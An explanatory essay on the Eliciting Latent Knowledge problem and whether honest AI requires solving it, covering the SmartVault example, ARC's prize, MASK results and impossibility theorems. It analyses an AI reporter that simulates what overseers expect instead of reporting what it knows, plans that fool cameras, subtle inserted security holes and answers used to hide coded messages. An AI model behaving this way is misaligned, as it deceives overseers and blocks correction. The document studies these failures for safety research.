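# Does Training an AI to Be Honest Require Solving Eliciting Latent Knowledge?

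## What an honesty target asks of an AI

In AI safety research, an honesty target is the aim of building an AI that reports its beliefs honestly, without also giving it the right values. Honesty here means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. This is much less than most people hope for when they talk about aligning AI with human interests, because an honest AI could still pursue goals that its makers would find appalling, as long as it admitted to them when asked.

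Some critics think the aim is more ambitious than it sounds. Their argument rests on a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem, ELK for short, is to find a training method that makes an AI report what it knows, including what its supervisors cannot see. The dispute is over whether anyone can train an honest AI without first solving ELK.

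### Why some researchers would settle for honesty

The appeal of an honesty target is easiest to see when training has gone wrong and nobody has noticed. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay, describes a robot that gets a reward each time it drops a strawberry in a bucket. Its makers think they have taught it to pick strawberries. But if strawberries were the only red things in the training field and the metal bucket was the brightest light source, the robot may have learned to throw red things at bright lights. One day it pulls off a stranger's red nose and throws it at a streetlamp. It is very hard to list in advance everything the robot should care about, but if it answers questions honestly, its makers can ask whether an action will hurt anyone. If it says yes, they can stop it, look for the fault and train it again.

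Under this plan, the AI supplies facts and forecasts, including some about its own intentions, and people decide what to do about them. The AI does not need to share anyone's view of what is good, which helps because people disagree about that.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) imagine a "truth serum" that makes any language model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, and consider how developers could use it. They could release the honest version. If the serum made the product worse, for example by making the model refuse to write harmless fiction, they could keep the honest version in-house and question it about the original model before releasing the original. More speculatively, they could use the honest version's assessments to help set the rewards while the original is still in training.

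Christiano and colleagues want honest answers for a related purpose. An AI might propose plans too complicated for people to follow, some of which would leave a security camera showing a diamond that a thief has already taken. A person choosing among the plans needs to know whether the camera shows what is really in the room. If the AI says no, she can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. She also doesn't have to work out the AI's motives, because the question is only about the diamond and the room. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano claims that eliciting such knowledge would go much of the way towards safe deployment of powerful AI, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it.

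A more radical proposal is to build an AI without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only makes predictions and whose training never rewards it for their effects. The system would also use its forecasts as a guardrail, withholding an answer when it predicts that answering would cause too much more harm than staying silent. The safety argument does not cover people misusing honest forecasts, which no honesty target could prevent.

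Honest answers from an AI would be most useful while people are still deciding how much access to give it. A sufficiently powerful AI could probably seize a power grid without fooling anyone, but it has to get into that position first. Before then, people could learn a lot from honest answers to "are you planning to disempower us?" and "how would you get round our safeguards?" Such answers would also help people who use one AI to supervise another. Supervisors have to ask about consequences as well as plans, because an AI may do great harm as a side effect of something else, and an honest account of its plans would not reveal that harm.

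AI companies already ask their models for honesty, mostly as one virtue among several. In its guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces in part, Anthropic says it wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", both because honesty is a core part of human ethics and because Claude talks with so many people that a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The guidance also lets Claude keep its opinions to itself. That is sensible in a product, but it would defeat the purpose of an honesty target, because an AI could avoid lying and still decline to discuss its plans, leaving its supervisors with nothing to act on.

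### Honesty without truth, and truth without honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. An answer can be one without being the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has a case of each. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George believes it does, so he is mistaken but not lying. The other is from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is hiding with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, says that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's answer is true even though he lied.

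Nobody can reasonably expect an AI to be right about everything, since it may lack the evidence. But Friedl and colleagues point out that even a system that knows little can always be honest, because honesty depends only on the system's own view of the world. An honest answer is therefore only as accurate as the belief behind it. Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor could be wrong because it had too little data or computing power, and still count as honest.

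Tests that ask a model factual questions and mark the answers therefore measure mainly what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and honesty separately. For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers asked a model about a fact several times in a neutral way and took its consistent answer as its belief. They also gave it a prompt with some incentive to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil. An answer under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (a correlation of −0.60). Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty more to design choices and later fine-tuning than to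 knowledge. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their lying rates are a poor guide to current models, but accuracy and honesty differed enough that a high factual score should not be read as a sign of honesty.

The test does assume that a model under no pressure says what it believes. Some assumption of that kind is hard to avoid, because nobody can look up a model's beliefs. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers decided in 2022 that they could not infer the beliefs of a "big black box" like InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, so they measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever nobody can tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. A standard can also leave belief out. *Truthful AI* (2021), for example, defines an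 AI's "lies" as "falsehoods that are actively selected for". That works where somebody can establish the facts independently, but people who favour an honesty target care most about the cases where nobody can.

### Training on feedback, and the questions it cannot reach

Developers shape the behaviour of a modern AI largely through feedback. The model gives an answer, a supervisor evaluates it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model so that similar answers become more likely if the evaluation was good and less likely if it was bad. The supervisor can be a person, a person with AI assistance, or an automated judge. Astral Codex Ten summarises the supervisor's message as "more like this" and "less like this".

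After enough of this feedback, the model also responds to cases that it never met in training. This is called generalisation, and it is the aim of training, but the feedback does not determine how the model generalises. In the essay's example, a model is asked "what happens when you break a mirror?" and replies "seven years of bad luck". The supervisor marks that wrong, and marks as right the reply that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious. She does the same for stepping on a crack. The model may have learned to tell the truth, or it may have learned to give that one reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. She can rule out the second possibility by adding the fork question to the training, with a severe shock as the right answer. Other rules still fit, such as "say what the most popular answer on Quora would say"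 (Quora is a website where the public answers questions). Each new example eliminates some of these rules, but the supervisor can never be sure that "tell the truth" is the only one left.

The supervisor can add only examples that she is able to mark. A question is checkable if she can reliably evaluate the answer, and uncheckable otherwise. Reliability matters because people mark answers even when they can't evaluate them well. They also mark for the wrong things. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should follow, observes that users report honesty as one of the qualities they most value in AI, but their approval in the moment rewards the opposite.

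Some questions are uncheckable because the supervisor lacks the evidence. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check an answer about rainfall against the report. They cannot check an answer about sunshine, which the reports don't measure, even though the AI may be able to make a good guess from the other readings. In other cases the supervisor has the evidence but cannot interpret it. For example, a person may be unable to read the raw output of a drone's laser scanner, which the drone's software uses to work out the size and distance of objects. Other uncheckable questions concern the AI itself, such as what it is trying to achieve.

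People can check more facts as their tools improve. Neptune is too faint for the naked eye, and in the 1840s astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from the calculated position. Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that people will ever be able to check every fact of interest.

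Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before a company uses them, shows the difficulty. Suppose a firm trains an AI to review code, and a skilled engineer marks its verdicts, correctly so far. Then she gets a change to the way the firm's online shop takes payments. She reads it, runs the tests and finds nothing wrong, but the AI has noticed that if two customers buy the last item at the same instant, the shop charges both of them. When she asks whether the code is correct, the honest answer is no, but she expects a yes and would mark it as right.

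With a bug like this one, the AI could point to the faulty line and the engineer would probably see the problem at once, so she can check the answer with a little help. Other faults may be too intricate to show anyone, and Wang and colleagues raise the worse possibility of a model that knowingly inserts security holes too subtle for its overseers to find. What the AI tells the engineer depends on what it learned from all the earlier reviews, in which the correct verdict and the engineer's verdict were the same. Friedl and colleagues use a similar code-checking case and note that even an AI with a perfect score in training may have learned to give either the correct verdict or the engineer's.

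### The claim in dispute

Critics of the honesty target argue that nobody can meet it without solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Training an AI to report its beliefs, they say, requires a way to access beliefs that supervisors cannot check, and finding such a way is the ELK problem.

Whether the critics are right depends on what "honest" and "solve" mean. The engineer might want an AI that answers sincerely about every fault in every program, including faults that no person could ever understand, or she might be content with one that seldom misleads her about the sort of code her firm writes. "Solve" can also be read in two ways. Friedl and colleagues begin with a short definition of ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI which honestly reports its beliefs. By that definition, anyone who trains a capable and honest AI has solved ELK, so the critics'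 claim is true by definition. A stricter wording from Christiano and colleagues, which Friedl and colleagues also quote, requires the strategy to work "no matter how [learning] shapes its mind internally". Under that wording the claim needs an argument, because a method without such a guarantee might still produce an honest AI.

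## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and has a vast number of sensors and moving parts that can work together to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she can't operate the machinery herself, so she builds an AI to do it.

### The vault and its predictor

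This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and produces the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for an action sequence whose predicted video would get a high rating, and carries it out. Nobody has to understand the actions, so the vault can defend the diamond in ways its owner would never have thought of. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a picture of an untouched room, can get just as high a rating.

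Extra cameras would make such tricks harder. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might get round any number. They would also rather avoid a world in which people keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's correct predictions of the video. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is latent knowledge, which the AI uses but does not output. To elicit it, developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

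To train the reporter on questions people can check, Christiano and colleagues imagine first letting a weaker AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering with the cameras is obvious. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow the plans, which is a case of easy-to-hard generalisation. This might work because the predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

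### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To show how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which depend on which. A small one might contain "a thief is in the building", "the alarm works" and "the alarm is ringing", with arrows from the first two to the third. Anyone who knows the values of some nodes can calculate probabilities for the others. If the alarm is silent, a thief is less likely but still possible, because the alarm may be broken.

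The predictor's net and a person's net can describe the same room with different nodes. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's net might have a single node for the diamond, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's nodes, sets the person's node to match, and answers from that node. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what the person would conclude from seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

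When a weak AI runs the vault, people can always tell what happened, so both reporters give the right answer. When a strong AI replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. As with the code reviewer, training does not favour the honest reporter, the direct translator. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the search for good-looking plans will again favour any plan that fools people.

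Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them while the direct translator is penalised for disagreeing. Christiano and colleagues mostly put these mistakes aside. They think careful labelling could make them very rare, for example with an AI critic that points out how a label might be wrong. They also argue that training might produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

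### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues examine possible solutions through a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker responds with a test case, which describes one way the predictor and the people might think, and with a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder can reply that the test case is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter instead. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

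The test case only has to be possible, not likely, because the aim is a strategy that works however learning shapes the AI. Nobody expects a real network to reason as neatly as a Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues think real systems probably do something similar some of the time. They also see no reason why a method that works on a messy predictor should fail on a tidy one. They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on roughly human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has found another.

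To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gives a bad answer even though the AI knows better. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of knowing, so it uses three informal tests. The AI must understand the question, which it probably does if it can predict how people would answer many hypothetical questions that use the same words. Its answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room. And it must know that the answer is wrong. The most convincing sign of this is that the AI correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

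An appendix to the 2021 report makes the last test more exact. Some feature of the AI's computation should reliably track the fact, and this should improve the AI's performance at its ordinary task. If something inside the predictor tracks whether the diamond is a fake, and this makes the video forecasts more accurate, it is fair to say that the predictor knows whether the diamond is a fake. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that these conditions are necessary for knowledge, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. That is good enough for rejecting strategies, because in the failures they describe the AI so clearly knows better that the definition hardly matters. It would be less satisfactory for accepting a strategy, since the remaining disputes would probably be about what the AI "really" knew.

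Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. Replacing the diamond with a fake and running off is clearly theft, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and a reporter may describe it either way.

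In another of their examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged his neurons. People have no explanation for such choices beyond chance, so the reporter may call the choice random. But if Alice asks him for the capital of France and a machine in his brain produces the word "Paris", it is clearly false that he learned the answer at school, and an honest reporter must not say that he did.

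Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser can leave the hard questions to their future selves. But such answers would not expose every kind of manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips, without his ever noticing anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with the many others that look equally good to him today, in nearly all of which he doesn't care about paperclips. They say finding out whether this approach is viable will take much more work.

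The last rule is that the honest system must take about as much computation to train as the ordinary one, run in about the same time, and do the original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Otherwise, somebody would have a strong incentive to build a system that needs less computation but gives no honest answers. The rule also makes the builder's task much harder, and some of the counterexamples would fail without it.

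### Better training examples

The builder first proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool them, then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer would give wrong answers in training, so the direct translator would do better.

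The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels unless the predictor has missed the trick, in which case the direct translator is wrong too. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that nobody knows. No observer, however thorough, would think to check for it, so the reporter fails to report it.

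The builder next proposes using AI assistants to help people run experiments, consider arguments and learn new concepts, until an operator can use and label tricks that nobody would understand today. Making the assistants trustworthy is itself a problem, which proposals such as debate between AIs aim to solve. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this problem is solved.

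The breaker replies that training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. A system that could also explain to a biologist why a particular protein folds as it does might cost far more to train. If so, assistants built on a similar budget could not teach people everything the predictor has learned. Even a reporter that simulated the best-informed people this budget could produce would miss tricks beyond their understanding. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), which announced a contest for new strategies, researchers at the Alignment Research Center expect that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or assistance. The counterexample therefore depends heavily on the cost rule, and it has much less force for anyone willing to pay far more for an honest system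 than for an ordinary one.

The builder can also try to use imitative generalisation directly. An automatic search looks for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would let her make the best predictions, with AI helping her use the changed net. She adopts this net, uses it to operate the vault and labels what happens.

The breaker points out that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone using that net could predict the video perfectly and have no idea how to say where the diamond is. The AI's concepts would not match human ones, a problem called ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare this person to people who receive from aliens the code of the simulation they live in. Civilisation might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the rules. If people had the code and could watch themselves in the simulation, they might see how it corresponds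 to ordinary life within a few years. But nobody has described how they would recognise the correct correspondence for any net they might receive. So the builder still has a net that predicts well and no reliable way to train a reporter for it.

A mismatch could take several forms. The AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, or it might predict society from laws about the spread of ideas that never mention an individual person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases in which the AI's computation doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognise. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the 2021 report, calls learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues say this mapping problem could be 50% or 5% of what remains, because an AI may also learn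 or plan internally in ways that two Bayes nets don't capture.

### Penalising the human simulator

ARC suspects that better data alone won't solve the problem, since the bad reporter can adapt to whatever labels people can produce. The other option is to make training favor the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well, which developers can do by adding a penalty that depends on how a reporter works inside.

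A penalty on complexity stops favoring the direct translator once the predictor is large enough, because the human simulator is then the simpler reporter. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, and the model of the person does not. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people in this world see only counts of living cells and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. If each object consists of more cells, the direct translator has to store larger patterns, but the rules for how objects behave, which the human simulator has to store, hardly change.

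Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar difficulty. The penalty is meant to favour looking up an answer over working out everything a person would believe, but even a look-up may take a long time if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes. Still, the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work in figuring out what is happening, so honesty might be the faster policy if the training questions forced the human simulator to do enough hard reasoning. Christiano and colleagues couldn't find such questions (an encrypted message, for instance, would stump both reporters), but they couldn't rule them out.

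"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and the human simulator needs it, while the direct translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. In the breaker's counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether he will take it. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" at that point, without using the later results that show whether he took the diamond.

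The direct translator is also more specialised. It might tell whether there is a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes of one particular predictor agree, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. The human simulator needs only the actions and video, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. But it could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This requires little memorising if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous net can be, such as one built from a few laws of physics.

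The most complicated penalty is for answers that don't fit together across many cases. Suppose some harmless-looking action leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, and the vault really stops the robber 1% of the time. The predictor has learned this, but people don't know the action matters. The diamond then looks safe in about half of these cases. The human simulator has no basis for favouring either explanation, so it reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1% and both in 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. A person could tell from the human simulator's figures that something was odd.

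A bad reporter could avoid this by finding the suspicious patterns and adjusting its answers to remove them. It would have to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker suggests that a model of intermediate size could find most of these errors with much less compute. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and they think some consistency check may give honesty a large advantage.

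None of the penalties works in every case, but working on them made Christiano and colleagues more optimistic. At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator. After finding several that handle the simplest version, they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental obstacle. Most of the remaining counterexamples assume a predictor far larger than the human model of the world, with knowledge that takes a great deal of computation to translate. The game can show that such a predictor would make a method fail, but experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces one.

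### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a new strategy. Entrants didn't have to solve the problem, but their strategy had to handle every known counterexample. According to ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry received the full $50,000, which ARC had reserved for an idea that it had not considered and that seemed especially promising or took a new idea to break. ARC was surprised by how many good submissions it received, but most of them explored approaches it had already thought of.

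Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but the reporter can also use its choice of words as a code that only the other AI can read. Entrants tried to prevent this by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that observation doesn't settle, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

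Another prize-winning idea was that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. A robber might put up a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. To penalise this jump, developers would have to measure how much the world has changed by looking inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the predictor only slightly but may correspond to a huge change in the world.

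The idea closest to ordinary practice was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a simple predictor, honesty may be the easiest policy to learn, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that starts using a second, very different way of making predictions alongside its old one. The reporter can't yet translate what the predictor knows through the new method, and adding a human simulator may be easier than learning to translate it. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge but not all of it, depending on how the predictor stores it, and the reporter's good record would make this hard to detect.

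### Where the worst case stands

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views. The report also expressed hope that by the end of 2022 researchers would have made significant progress or have a clear idea of why the problem is hard.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, takes another approach to the example of the diamond and the cameras. It proposes finding the normal reason why a predicted video shows a diamond, then checking whether the same reason accounts for each new prediction. If the diamond appears on camera for some other reason, people should be suspicious. This approach would not require a complete translation between the AI's concepts and human ones, but it would require a good account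 of what it means to explain a network's behaviour.

Most of ARC's recent work has been on that requirement. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports doing this for a simple kind of wide network with random weights. Extending the method to trained networks, the kind whose knowledge anyone would want to elicit, is a further step.

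Work on the anomaly detection itself has made less progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an Alignment Research Center researcher who stresses that he isn't speaking for the whole organisation says that it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic.

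Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, estimates in *returning to arc* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it did, developers might be able to predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He considers it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that explanations for neural networks are practical to find at less than even. In 2021 he gave 50% odds on a different question, whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists at all.

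None of these accounts from 2025 and 2026 reports a worst-case solution, and Friedl and colleagues have published theorems on the limits of any solution. In a 2026 discussion of which alignment research AI systems could safely automate, researchers at Anthropic still class eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as hard to supervise. They recommend starting with problems that have public benchmarks, such as the MASK test for dishonesty, where an automated researcher's mistakes would show up in the scores. A flawed solution to a problem like ELK might convince the people checking it.

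## Why honesty is said to require eliciting latent knowledge

The critics' argument doesn't depend on vaults or diamonds. It applies to any AI that learns from supervisors' feedback, including the code reviewer that learns from an engineer's verdicts. It has four premises:

1. An honesty target covers uncheckable questions.
2. Feedback in training can depend only on what supervisors are able to evaluate.
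3. On that feedback, a direct translator and a human simulator score equally well.
4. Nothing else in training is sure to favour the direct translator.

Training therefore does not ensure honesty unless developers have a method that favours the direct translator, and finding such a method is the ELK problem.

### What feedback can reach

Someone could reject premise 1 by accepting an AI that is honest only about things its supervisors could check. Such an AI would save them work, but it wouldn't help with the questions that make people want to train an AI to be honest, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room.

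Premise 2 follows almost directly from the meaning of "uncheckable". Developers usually can't observe the AI's beliefs either, so they can't reward answers for matching those beliefs. They can reward true answers where they know the truth, and hope this makes the AI honest.

Economists know how to get people to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the object is worth to them. A forecaster has a similar incentive to be honest if her pay depends, by the right formula, on the probabilities she gave and on what then happened. But the auctioneer rewards honesty immediately by handing over the object, and whoever pays the forecaster has to find out what happened. Friedl and colleagues point out that the goal of ELK is different, because developers want an AI that answers honestly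 whenever they ask, including when no reward depends on the answer.

### Ten thousand labelled programs

Suppose the firm trains its AI reviewer on 10,000 programs by asking whether each one is correct, and the engineer labels them all accurately. Suppose the AI can also tell whether each program is correct. The direct translator reports what the AI knows about the program, and the human simulator gives the verdict it expects from the engineer. Both answer every question correctly, so the feedback doesn't favor either one.

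Now suppose the engineer always misses bugs that appear only when two customers act at the same time, and 100 of the programs have such a bug and no other fault. She labels these 100 correct. The human simulator has learned what she misses, so it also answers "correct" and its error rate stays at zero. The direct translator reports the bugs, so its answers disagree with her labels and its error rate rises to 1%. Training therefore favours the human simulator, which is dishonest.

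Random mistakes would do less damage. If the engineer had mislabelled 100 programs by occasionally clicking the wrong button, nothing in a program would show that she would mislabel it. The best prediction of her verdict would be the right answer, so both reporters would make 100 errors unless the AI memorised the individual programs.

Predictable mistakes count against the direct translator, but they don't favor only the human simulator. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many other reporters can fit the training questions. One would translate honestly in most cases but copy the engineer when a bug involves simultaneous customers. It would also make no errors on the training questions. It would be better than a full human simulator, but it would still hide the bugs that the engineer can't find herself.

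Astral Codex Ten argues that after a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, but "tell the questioner what she thinks is the truth" still does. This is too strong as a prediction about training, because the outcome also depends on which rules the training method tends to learn. Suppose developers had a penalty that counted against the human simulator as much as 150 errors. The direct translator, with its 100 errors, would then score better, and would keep doing so until the number of predictable mistakes in the labels reached 150. Without the penalty, one such mistake could be enough to favor the human simulator.

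Christiano and colleagues expect any method that favours the honest reporter on perfect labels to leave a margin of error for some labelling mistakes, so they treat such mistakes as the lesser problem. If the honest reporter could be learned from only 10,000 examples, they say, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suspect that learning it would take many more examples in the hardest cases, where translating is complicated.

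They also suggest ways to keep mistakes within the margin. Supervisors could penalise an answer only if it is clearly worse than some alternative, so that training doesn't punish honest answers over small differences of judgement. Developers could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's behaviour, and relabel or remove them.

### Theorems about honest agents

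Friedl and colleagues formalize the argument with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node, one for decisions and one for the score the AI is trained to raise. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see. In the code-review case, the diagram has nodes for whether the code is correct, the AI's answer, the evaluator's verdict and the score, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

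An answer is truthful if it matches a diagram of the world. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable, given what the AI can see, according to a second diagram that describes the AI's beliefs about the world. An AI that puts the chance of sunshine at 60%, rain at 20% and fog at 20% is therefore honest if it says "the sun is shining". The definition does not allow for answers like "probably" or "I don't know".

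The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which get the highest possible expected score however circumstances change. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero, and developers score the AI's answers against another station's readings. A robustly capable AI that learns of the fault will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other instruments.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues explain them with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he makes an honest mistake that nobody in his position could have avoided. The other has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. His mistake is also honest, but he makes it because he misunderstands his situation. The theorem's conditions rule out both kinds of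 mistake. If the evidence available to an agent settles the question and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always true.

For such agents, rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honest ones. This condition is hard to meet, since wind and temperature readings rarely settle whether the sun was shining. But rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the evidence is incomplete. If video officials check every call after the match and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, his best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely right.

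Evaluators in training, however, can make mistakes. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. The labels on the 100 mislabelled programs are mistakes of this kind.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where every training label is correct. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

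The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers are best for both goals. In some case outside training, the evaluator errs, and the best answer for one goal is a bad answer for the other. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator's verdict does perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.

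The theorems assume that the AI and the world share the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that the AI and its developers understand the question in the same way. These strong assumptions mostly make honesty easier, so dropping them would not help avoid the conclusion.

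The assumption that the agent is optimal is different because it makes dishonesty certain in Theorem 5.1. An optimal agent copies the engineer's mistakes on 100 programs out of 10,000 because that raises its score. A real network might never learn to copy those mistakes, or might learn to only after much more training. Theorem 5.1 therefore describes the behavior that training rewards, which a real network may not learn.

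### Supervisors who see only text

Mason and Anand (2026) present another pair of theorems in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They define "epistemic honesty" by results, requiring the model to very probably give the correct answer when a question has an answer in the world, and to very probably decline to answer when it has none.

The first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. But the model cannot tell which is the case, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore cannot answer correctly 90% of the time when the study exists and also decline 90% of the time when it doesn't, because those probabilities would add up to 180%.

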